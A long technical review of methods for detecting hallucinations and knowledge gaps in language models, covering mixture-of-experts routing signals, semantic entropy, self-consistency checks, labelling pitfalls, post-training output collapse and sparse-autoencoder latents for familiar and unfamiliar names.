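The left side is the variance of the outputs, and the right side is their average squared length minus the squared length of their average. The two sides are equal for any list of vectors, such as wind readings from several weather stations. With equal weights, both sides are 2 for the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 if both outputs are (1, 1). The proof starts by treating the experts as an ensemble and then labels the left side epistemic. It correctly shows how to calculate the spread, but it assumes the link between that spread and missing knowledge.

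Two papers published about a month apart disagree about whether router entropy reflects aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Saliencro and colleagues treat the sharpness of the router as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and only the disagreement between outputs as epistemic. The InnerExpert paper justifies router entropy as a sign that the model may lack knowledge about the input, which would make it epistemic.

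CARE's experiments modestly support using these signals to detect unusual questions. A score that averages router entropy and disagreement separated ordinary questions from shifted ones with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.651 for router entropy alone, 0.640 for the model's highest answer probability, and 0.638 for what the paper describes as a proxy for a deep ensemble. However, an appendix describes the shifted questions as a "harder-and-flatter" version of the same subjects. If "flatter" refers to the router's weights, as it does elsewhere in the paper, a score that includes router entropy has a built-in advantage. The shifted questions are also hard or ambiguous, and the test does not measure whether the training data contained a particular fact.

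### A detector that combines the signals

InnerExpert, published in August 2026, tests routing signals directly on hallucinations. Its training data comes from about 2,300 news-quiz questions from January 2024 to December 2025. OLMoE and Gemma 4 each answered every question twice, once with a passage of evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence, labelled it as hallucinated or not, and marked the hallucinated words.

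InnerExpert records the routing signals at every layer while a model writes, along with two signals that any language model has, one computed from the hidden states and one from attention. This gives 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE and 4,470 for Gemma. At least three quarters of these are each expert's share of use in each layer. A small classifier scores each token from these numbers, and the highest token score is the answer's score.

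The researchers tested the detector on 365 news questions from the first half of 2026 and on 200 questions from each of four other sets: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), NQ-Open (real search queries) and FreshQA (questions about changing facts). The table gives answer-level AUROCs averaged over the five sets.

| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
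|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Expert similarity | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Expert entropy | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Hidden-state score (no routing) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Attention score (no routing) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| HaluNet (no routing) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| InnerExpert, all signals | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Router entropy and expert similarity did worst, although they have the clearest theoretical link to uncertainty. Each scored above 0.5 on one model and below it on the other, so its relationship to hallucination reversed between OLMoE and Gemma. A signal that reflects missing knowledge should have the same relationship to hallucination in both models.

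The signals based on expert use did better, especially on Gemma, where expert entropy (apparently the entropy of the shares of use) nearly matched the full detector. But these scores also depend on how one combines the values from many layers and tokens. For a single layer and token, the effective number of experts always rises with the Gini impurity, so the two must rank answers identically. Their averages in the table still differ by 0.09 on OLMoE, presumably because of how the values were combined.

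The most useful comparison is HaluNet, a neural network trained on the same labels that uses token probabilities, entropies and hidden states but no routing signals. The researchers had to rebuild it from its published description because no code was available. InnerExpert beat it by 0.03 on OLMoE and 0.01 on Gemma.

Even the larger of these margins depends on few answers. On OLMoE, HaluNet did better than InnerExpert on the news questions (AUROC 0.95 against 0.93) and SQuAD (0.88 against 0.79). InnerExpert's advantage came from the other three sets, where the judge labelled nearly all of OLMoE's answers as hallucinations. The exceptions were only 19 of 400 answers on TruthfulQA, 19 on NQ-Open and 22 on FreshQA. With so few negative cases, AUROC can vary a good deal by chance.

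The paper doesn't test how much routing contributes by training the same classifier without the routing signals. Its appendices score single signals and the full combination, but the full combination also includes the hidden-state and attention signals, which do well alone. The small margin over HaluNet is only indirect evidence for routing, because HaluNet uses a different classifier as well as different inputs.

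### Hallucination, or a missing passage?

InnerExpert may have learned partly to recognize whether the prompt contained evidence. In the training data, that alone nearly settled the label.

| Share of training answers labelled hallucinated | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence in the prompt | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| With evidence in the prompt | 66.2% | 13.3% |

A rule that flags an answer exactly when the prompt contained no evidence passage would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the OLMoE training labels and 0.86 on the Gemma labels. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of hallucinated answers it flags and the share of other answers it does not flag, which for Gemma are 1,980 of 2,289 and 2,009 of 2,347. The rule needs no information about the model's internal state, and a user who typed the prompt already knows whether it contained a passage.

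A classifier could easily pick this up from routing. InnerExpert records signals only for the words the model writes, but attention carries information from the prompt into each of them. Routing also reveals a lot about a text. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that predicted the type of task from routing patterns and another that recovered much of the text from a record of which experts the model selected.

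Answer length may be a second shortcut. In the paper's examples, Gemma replied with just "19%" or "Queen Mary 2" when it had a passage, and usually with full sentences when it had none. Expert use accumulates over an answer, so its spread depends partly on the number of words. Perplexity's result on OLMoE also suggests that something simple separates the two groups. Its AUROC was only 0.17, but reversing the score would have given 0.83, not far below the full detector.

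The paper doesn't report separate results for answers with and without evidence, which would show how much of InnerExpert's performance comes from such shortcuts. It is also inconsistent about the test data. According to the main text, only the news questions and SQuAD had answers with evidence, but a table in the appendix lists 200 such answers for each of the other three sets.

In the case that matters for Halvorsen, where the model answers without evidence, the judge called all but 6 of the 2,318 OLMoE answers in the classifier's training set hallucinated. Six is far too few for a classifier to learn how right answers differ from wrong ones. Gemma's training set had 338 answers that the judge did not call hallucinated. Choosing recent news ensured that many of the answers were missing from the data the language models were trained on, but the experiment had no matching group of questions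 whose answers were known to be in that data.

The labels are also a problem, because the judge assessed whether the evidence supported an answer. One question asked who had won a film festival's award for best director. The passage mentioned only "the 'Barbie' director", and Gemma, which had the passage, replied "Greta Gerwig". The judge labelled this correct answer a hallucination, presumably because the name did not appear in the passage, so a fact the model had recalled from training was counted as an error. A single human annotator agreed with the judge on 173 of 200 sampled answers. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, only the judge considered the answer hallucinated.

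Recording and scoring InnerExpert's signals roughly tripled the time OLMoE took to write 100 tokens, from 1.1 to 3.5 seconds, although methods that generate several extra answers took about 6 seconds or more. The threshold for flagging a token was also unreliable. With the classifier that had the best AUROC on Gemma, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.78 on the news questions but between 0.12 and 0.18 on the other four sets. As the paper notes, the method by design assigns low uncertainty to a falsehood that the model learned from its training data.

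### Routing records and fine-tuning texts

Tan and colleagues asked a narrower question about exposure, with a design that removes most of the shortcuts that complicate InnerExpert. They tested whether router telemetry, the logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, reveals which texts a company used to fine-tune the model. A company may keep these logs to balance the load on its machines, for example. This is membership inference with routing as an additional source of information.

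They fine-tuned three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and LLaMA-MoE-v2, on scientific papers, computer code or Wikipedia articles. For each combination of model and text type, they made four versions, each trained once on its own set of 1,500 to 2,500 texts, and held back an equal number of similar texts. They trained a classifier on three of the versions and applied it to the fourth. Classifiers given only the texts had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53, so differences in style or date could not explain the results.

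The comparison method already combined about a dozen measures of how well the model predicts a text, including changes relative to the public model before fine-tuning. In all nine combinations, adding each expert's average weight on the text raised the share of fine-tuning texts that the classifier caught, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. These figures are for a threshold at which the classifier wrongly flags 1% of held-out texts. Using a record of which experts the router selected, instead of their weights, gave similar gains of 2.8 to 10.4 points.

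The researchers also varied the method of fine-tuning for OLMoE on scientific papers.

| Fine-tuning method | Caught without routing | Caught with routing |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| All parameters except the router | 86.1% | 95.2% |
| LoRA adapters | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Instruction format, all parameters | 86.2% | 93.0% |

Freezing the router did not change the benefit, so the trace of the texts cannot be in the router's own parameters. It must reach the router through the hidden states, which change because fine-tuning alters the rest of the network.

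An OLMoE hidden state has 2,048 numbers, but the router compares it with only 64 vectors, so the router responds to at most 64 independent directions and is unaffected by the rest. In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues reduced the hidden states to those directions and trained a classifier to recognize fine-tuning texts. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC was close to 0.5, as it should be. After one pass through the texts it was 0.522, and after two it was 0.661, whether or not the router was frozen. The same number of randomly chosen directions gave 0.515 and 0.594. The router therefore responds to a part of the hidden state that carries somewhat more of the signal than a random part does, but the signal is also present outside that part. Someone with direct access to the hidden states would not need the router, and models without experts have hidden states too.

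These results do not carry over to facts learned in pretraining. The method depends on comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and pretraining has no equivalent earlier version. The method also needs at least one similar model trained on known texts, and training one on trillions of tokens takes vastly more compute than fine-tuning one on a few thousand documents. Fine-tuning texts are also the last a model sees, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training are easier to detect. Even without routing, the AUROCs in these fine-tuning experiments were between 0.98 and 1.00, while the tests in OLMo-Detect averaged 0.55 on pretraining data.

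Tan and colleagues did not test texts from pretraining. The near-chance result before fine-tuning is not evidence about such texts, because the classifier was sorting texts that the company had not yet used. Like other membership tests, the method also needs the text itself, and a question about Halvorsen does not include it.

### Distributions over routes and expert weights

Another line of work builds an ensemble by varying the network itself instead of comparing its parts. The model answers the same question several times, using different routes or slightly different experts each time. Each run produces probabilities for complete answers, so we can compare the runs with measures such as mutual information.

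*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* replaces the router's fixed choice with a distribution. The thesis first shows that ordinary routing is unstable. In a 3-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM, adding a little random noise to the ordinary router's input changed which experts it selected. The overlap between the experts selected before and after averaged 0.65, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight that share six experts, for example, have an overlap of 6/10. A single route therefore depends partly on small differences in the input, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one.

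The thesis tests six ways of making the router probabilistic. Some vary its parameters, for instance by applying dropout or training ten routers. Two add a small network that predicts a bell-shaped distribution for the experts' scores and draws scores from it. The last adjusts how randomly the router selects experts. All six raised the overlap to between 0.82 and 0.90.

The thesis tests the method on unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning the model on elementary science questions and measuring whether the entropy of its final prediction separates these from medical entrance exam questions. The ordinary router gave an AUROC of 0.762. Dropout raised it to 0.793, and the best method, which also models how the experts' scores vary together, raised it to 0.853. The improvement shows that uncertainty about the route can make the output probabilities more informative, although medical vocabulary alone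 could account for the separation.

Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, leave the router alone and put the distribution on the experts' parameters. They start from a fine-tuned model and use a Laplace approximation, which treats each parameter as a bell curve centred on its trained value. The curve is narrow if changing the parameter would quickly make the model's predictions worse, and wide if the data hardly constrain it. For a single parameter, the variance is

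variance = 1 / (*F* + *λ*)

where *F* measures how strongly the data constrain the parameter and *λ* is a constant that keeps the variance finite. With *λ* = 1, a parameter with *F* = 99 has a variance of 0.01, and one with *F* = 0 has a variance of 1. Each expert's *F* adds up contributions only from tokens that the router sent to it, so an expert that received few tokens is more uncertain. To limit the computation, the method covers only the second of the two layers inside each expert and approximates how its parameters vary together.

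This is closer to epistemic uncertainty than the angle between two outputs is, because more data would make the curves narrower. However, the data here are the fine-tuning examples, at most 40,000 multiple-choice or true-or-false questions for each model. The variance measures how well those questions determine the experts' parameters, but the model would have had to learn Halvorsen's birthplace in pretraining.

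As with LoRA ensembles, the variants in both methods share most of their parameters, so they may make the same guess. In the thesis, every probabilistic router starts from the same trained router, and all routes pass through the same experts and attention layers. The Laplace approximation places all its variants around one trained model.

Most of the reported benefits concern calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. A group with 90% confidence and 70% correct answers has a gap of 20 points. On the elementary science questions, the best router in the thesis reduced this error by more than 94% with about the same accuracy. Dialameh and colleagues report a lower error than a comparable method for LoRA adapters on five of six question sets with Qwen1.5-MoE. With DeepSeekMoE-16B,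 they report the lowest error on every set among the methods they compared.

Better calibration does not necessarily make wrong answers easier to identify. If an overconfident model gives every answer a confidence of 95%, but only 70% of its answers are right, lowering every confidence to 70% removes the calibration error. Right and wrong answers still have the same score, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

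## Disagreement among repeated answers from one model

A user can ask one model the same question ten times and compare the answers. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works even on commercial models whose parameters and token probabilities are hidden.

Repeated answers differ because software picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software uses those probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token. The model's parameters stay the same, so ten answers are ten draws from one distribution, whereas each member of a deep ensemble has its own distribution.

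Mutual information, which measures disagreement among ensemble members, is zero by definition when the ensemble has only one member. The total entropy is then the entropy of that member's prediction. Like any entropy from a single model, the spread of repeated answers therefore cannot show whether the model is guessing between two towns or choosing between a company's two founders, both correct answers.

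### Semantic entropy, step by step

Counting different answers requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further and tested it widely. The method collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups.

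Suppose a model gives ten answers about Halvorsen's birthplace.

| Group | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | "She was born in Bergen" (twice), "Bergen", "Halvorsen was born in Bergen", "Her birthplace is Bergen" | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Trondheim | "Trondheim", "She was born in Trondheim", "Her birthplace is Trondheim" | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Tromsø | "Tromsø" | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Oslo | "She was born in Oslo" | 0.1 | 0.332 |
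| **Semantic entropy** | | | **1.685 bits** |

Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Bergen" and "She was born in Bergen" therefore belong together. "She was born in Norway" would form a separate group, because being born in Bergen implies being born in Norway but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether one answer implied another. They compared each new answer with only the first answer in each existing group.

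Without the grouping, the ten answers about Halvorsen have nine different wordings and an entropy of 3.12 bits. If the model named the champion's birthplace correctly ten times in ten different wordings, the entropy would be higher, at 3.32 bits. Semantic entropy correctly ranks the Halvorsen question higher, at 1.685 bits compared with zero for the champion.

The table uses the discrete version of the method, which only counts answers. The standard version gives each group the combined probability of its answers, rescaled so that the group probabilities add up to 1. The two versions performed about equally well in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

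Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the model's distribution over answers. Their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but a model that treats all 365 birthdays as equally likely has an entropy of 8.5 bits. Ten answers can also miss a less likely answer entirely. A model that gives Bergen a probability of 90% and Trondheim 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but there is a 35% chance that all ten answers will be Bergen and the estimated entropy will be zero.

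If a question has only one right answer, a split means that some of the answers are wrong. At least five of the ten answers about Halvorsen must be wrong, whichever town is correct. But a split does not prove that the training data lacked the fact, since a model trained on text that included the fact only a few times may give it in only some of its answers.

### The experiments of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

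The researchers tested six chat or instruction-following models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1, to measure entropy, and once at temperature 0.1, which was taken as its best answer. The detector had to predict whether that best answer was wrong.

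Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The averages for semantic entropy ranged from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes.

A model asked to continue a biography several times may write about the person's family once and her career the next time, so the continuations can differ without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy, computed over these answers and the original claim, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

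The 21 people in those biographies had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, so a model should have gaps in its knowledge of them. However, the dataset has no comparison group of well-documented people, and none of the experiments checked which facts were in the training data. The AUROCs therefore measure how well semantic entropy predicts errors, and are only indirect evidence that it is linked to exposure in training. Farquhar and colleagues also say they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

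Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When a model was asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The method put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the reference answer gave only the year.

### Other ways to compare answers

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. Other self-consistency checks score a particular answer by comparing it with the rest. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a framework for detecting hallucinations, does this by counting words. It adds the answer under test to the sampled answers and estimates the probability of each word *t* as

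*p*(*t*) = (count of *t* + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

For simplicity, suppose each of the ten answers above was just the town's name. If the answer under test is "Oslo", there are 11 words in total and two of them are "Oslo", so *p* is 3/15, or 0.20. For "Bergen", *p* is 7/15, or 0.47. Oslo would therefore be more suspicious. The full version also pools the probabilities of words with very similar meanings.

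Another check, Self-Detection, rephrases the question five times, groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy. The idea is that rewording the question may change a guess but should not change the answer when the fact is well learned. Kang and colleagues compared Self-Detection with semantic entropy on trivia, grade-school mathematics and biographies. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Question set | Llama 3 8B, semantic entropy | Llama 3 8B, rephrasing | GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini, rephrasing |
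|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.799 |
| Mathematics | 0.699 | 0.556 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| Biographies | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Rephrasing gave no clear advantage on any set. Both methods did worse on biographies than on trivia, although biographies consist of the kind of detail most likely to be missing from training data. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of splitting long texts into claims.

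Repeated sampling may also be more work than it needs to be. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the token entropies of a single answer. They collect token entropies from answers known to be right and write *F*(*h*) for the share of those that are no higher than *h*. The score of a new answer is

score = √(*F*(average entropy) × *F*(highest entropy))

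If an answer's average token entropy is at the 80th percentile of the reference tokens and its highest token entropy is at the 99th, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89. The highest entropy matters because most of the uncertainty in "She was born in Bergen" falls on the first token of the town's name. Across ten models and eight question sets, Villani and colleagues report that this score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several answers. This is plausible because sampling only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed, but the score requires access to those probabilities.

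### Scoring errors that looked like progress

An AUROC for hallucination detection depends on correct labels for the answers, and many studies have assigned those labels by word overlap. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then divides twice its length by the combined length of the two texts. Studies commonly label an answer a hallucination if this score is below 0.3.

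If the reference is "Florence", the answer "Dante was born in Florence" scores 2/6, or 0.33, and passes. "The poet Dante was born in Florence" scores 2/8, or 0.25, and counts as a hallucination. The answer "1 October 1989" has the wrong year but passes with 0.67 because it shares two of its three words with the reference "1 October 1998".

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this distorts results. Three annotators judged 200 answers from a Mistral model, selected to represent cases where ROUGE-L and a language-model judge disagreed. The annotators found that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. The selection probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

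The researchers then tested detectors on three question sets with a Llama and a Mistral model, using both kinds of labels. The largest drop was in perplexity's score with Mistral on real search queries, from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, calculated relative to the lower score, but it is 31% relative to the higher one. Semantic entropy was the most stable method, with its average score changing from 0.751 to 0.760 with Llama and from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral.

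Long answers explain much of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalizes extra words, so a detector that reacts to length can score well without detecting errors. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC on the search queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964, even though this added no new content.

Length still helped to identify wrong answers when the judge's labels were used, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included a few example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 with Llama and 0.713 with Mistral. Semantic entropy was slightly better on average, at 0.773 and 0.732, but it was also correlated with length, at 0.44 and 0.63.

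Labels can also favour consistency checks more directly. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, found that semantic entropy and similar scores varied greatly between models and datasets, and proposed combining them. They counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference by ROUGE-L. Under this rule, a question with 17 right answers and three wrong ones counts as a hallucination, even if the model's most likely answer is correct. The label therefore depends partly on agreement between answers, which the detectors also measure.

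Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a related problem in widely used test collections, where a simple comparison of texts detected hallucinations almost perfectly without any information from inside the model. They then tested 22 methods on 12 open models under conditions designed to remove such shortcuts. Most established methods performed near chance, and the only consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on hidden states.

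### Putting a candidate answer into the prompt

A model's answers to a repeated question may differ because it doesn't know the answer or because several answers are good, and repeating the question cannot distinguish these cases. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that adds one of the model's answers to the prompt as a possible answer, then asks the question again. If this suggestion shifts the next answer, they treat the shift as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge.

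Suppose ten thousand well-informed people each name one founder of a company that has two. Hearing one person name the first founder gives the next person no new information, so her choice need not change. If a model's probabilities match those people's answers, seeing one founder's name in the prompt should not change them either. But if a model has only a vague preference among Norwegian towns, the word "Bergen" in the prompt can act as evidence about Halvorsen and make the model more likely to answer "Bergen".

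The score is the mutual information between the first and second answers. If *Q*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of answering *a* and then *b*, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the probabilities of the two answers taken separately, it is

I = Σ *Q*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*Q*(*a*, *b*) / (*Q*₁(*a*) *Q*₂(*b*))]

The score is zero if the second answer does not depend on the first. The mutual information here is between two answers from the same model, whereas in ensembles it is between an answer and the model that gave it. The table shows the formula applied to four invented cases.

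| Question and behaviour | First answer | Chance that the second repeats it | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, suggestion has no effect | 50% each | 50% | 0 |
| Halvorsen, model follows the suggestion | 50% each | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Founder, model prefers to name the other one | 50% each | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Halvorsen, model always answers Bergen | 100% Bergen | 100% | 0 |

The test works as intended in the first two rows. In the third, the model has learned both founders' names but treats the suggestion as an answer already given, so it gets the same score as a model that is guessing. In the fourth, the model is wrong about Halvorsen but always gives the same answer, so there is no disagreement to measure.

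A tester could address the fourth case by suggesting a town that the model did not name. If the model drops Bergen when the tester suggests Oslo, its preference for Bergen was weak. But if the model learned an error from many copies of the same false statement, it may keep that answer as consistently as it would keep a true one.

A shift may also reflect how readily a model goes along with a user. A model that post-training has made too agreeable might accept a wrong birthplace for the champion, even though it gives the right one when asked directly. Before interpreting a shift on other questions, testers would need to check how much suggestions change the model's answers about facts it recalls reliably. Kang and colleagues list the method in their survey but do not test it, so their results do not show whether it beats semantic entropy.

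### Fewer different answers after post-training

How much a model's answers vary depends on post-training as well as on what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model asked about Halvorsen answers Bergen with a probability of 50%, and post-training raises this to 95% without teaching the model anything about Halvorsen. The chance that all ten answers name Bergen rises from 0.1% to 60%, so semantic entropy is often at its minimum even though the subject is unfamiliar.

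*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) cites eight studies that found less varied output after post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the effect by applying a form of semantic entropy to features of generated stories, such as their location. Post-trained models had much lower entropy than their base versions, and larger post-trained models generally had lower entropy than smaller ones. However, a story can be set almost anywhere, so the variety lost was aleatoric. If post-training only stopped a model from switching between two founders who were equally good answers, it would remove a false alarm and make semantic entropy more useful.

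*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct measurements on factual questions. It collected ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and counted how often all ten fell into one group. Some of the models were also publicly available in an intermediate version, trained on example answers but not yet given preference training, which teaches a model to favour the higher-rated of two answers.

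| Model | Base model | After example answers | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not measured | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, based on Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

The effect varied greatly between models, and in Zephyr most of it came from training on preferences. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. In a smaller test with five answers per question, all five answers still fell into a single group for 38% of questions at a temperature of 1.5. This fits a finding cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training.

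Liu's grouping method may exaggerate the change in meaning. It merges two answers if at least 40% of the adjacent character pairs found in either answer appear in both. "She was born in Bergen" and "She was born in Trondheim" share 14 of 27 such pairs, or 52%, so the method would treat them as the same answer. Post-trained models tend to use more uniform sentences than base models, so part of the increase could come from wording alone. The paper also gives inconsistent results for longer answers, reporting a single group for 33.5% of questions in one place and 8% in another, both with a limit of 200 tokens.

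These figures also don't measure how much worse error detection became. Semantic entropy is always zero when a question's answers form a single group, so its AUROC on such questions is 0.5 by definition. Semantic entropy with a proper test of mutual implication also reached only 0.51 on the 200 questions, but TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one should repeat it consistently with or without post-training. On trivia, semantic entropy still reached 0.813 with GPT-4o-mini in Kang and colleagues' comparison, and all the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested had been through post-training.

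Token probabilities may keep some of the information that sampled answers lose. In Zephyr, average token entropy fell by about a third between the base model and the finished model. On TruthfulQA questions where all the sampled answers fell into a single group, token entropy still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.60, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on. Liu tested compressed models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

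If a finished model answers "Bergen" all ten times it is asked for Halvorsen's birthplace, its training data may have included her birthplace from a reliable source or from a source that was wrong. The data may also have included nothing about her, in which case the model is guessing a large Norwegian town and post-training has made it give the same guess every time. Semantic entropy is zero in all three cases, and another hundred answers would not distinguish them.

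## Internal signals that a name or subject is familiar

A model's hidden states might show whether it was trained on text about Halvorsen, although ten identical answers about her do not. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can record these states while it processes her name, before it generates any text, and compare them with its states for the tennis champion.

In the prompt "Marit Halvorsen was born in", the name takes up several tokens. A model reads from left to right, so only the last of these tokens can draw on the whole name. Attention heads are parallel units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the early layers, they combine the parts of the name at its last token. If the model has learned facts about the person, heads in later layers extract the relevant fact and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

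Other researchers had traced this process in earlier models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They ran a model on one prompt about a song familiar to it and another about an unfamiliar song. They then copied hidden states from the first run into the second and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first run's answer.

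### Latents for known and unknown names

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for one recognizable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the whole state as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *aⱼ dⱼ*

Each *dⱼ* is a fixed direction, *aⱼ* measures how strongly that direction is present in the hidden state *h*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers call each *aⱼ* a latent. Training penalizes both the error of this approximation and the number of latents above zero, so only a few latents are active for any token. Researchers work out what a latent responds to by looking at texts that activate it.

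To find latents that respond to familiar names, Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They had the model complete statements about each one's attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date or teams. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

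"Known" therefore means that the model could answer, not that the training data contained the subject. A player counted as known if the model got the birth date and team right, even if it got the birthplace wrong. A lucky guess at a song's genre or a city's country could also help a subject count as known, and a subject could count as unknown because the model failed to recall facts it had seen many times. The researchers accepted these errors because they needed only a rough division.

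They gave each latent a separation score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For example, a latent that is active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. As a yes-or-no detector, it would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.925. To find latents for unknown names, the researchers subtracted the rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones.

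A latent could score well on players but be useless for songs, so they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of subject. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four types were also in these middle layers.

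The best latent for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. Both "Wilson" and "Brown" are common names, so the latent does not respond only to rare tokens. However, discarding the subjects with one right answer probably made the separation look clearer than it would be in practice. Many of those subjects may have had modest coverage in the training data, and such subjects are the hardest for a detector to classify.

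A more direct check of exposure used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. On these titles, latents for unknown names were active more often and latents for known names less often. Some of the titles may still have been in the data, for instance because an older song has the same name.

### Changing the signal

A latent can track familiarity without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state while the model ran:

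new *h* = *h* + *α dⱼ*

They put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted how often it declined to answer because it lacked the information. The unmodified model declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the instruction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of subject. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

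The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and a change that large might disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the latent's usual role. The researchers therefore ran the same test with ten random latents for comparison. When they also altered the model's parameters so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

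The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions as a chat model is. This suggests that the later training connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal.

Steering also affected recall. In the heads that copy attributes, the end of the prompt attended more to the name when the subject was known. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known subjects, and adding the known-name direction increased it. So if the unknown-name latent wrongly activates on an unusual name, it could make a stored fact harder to recall.

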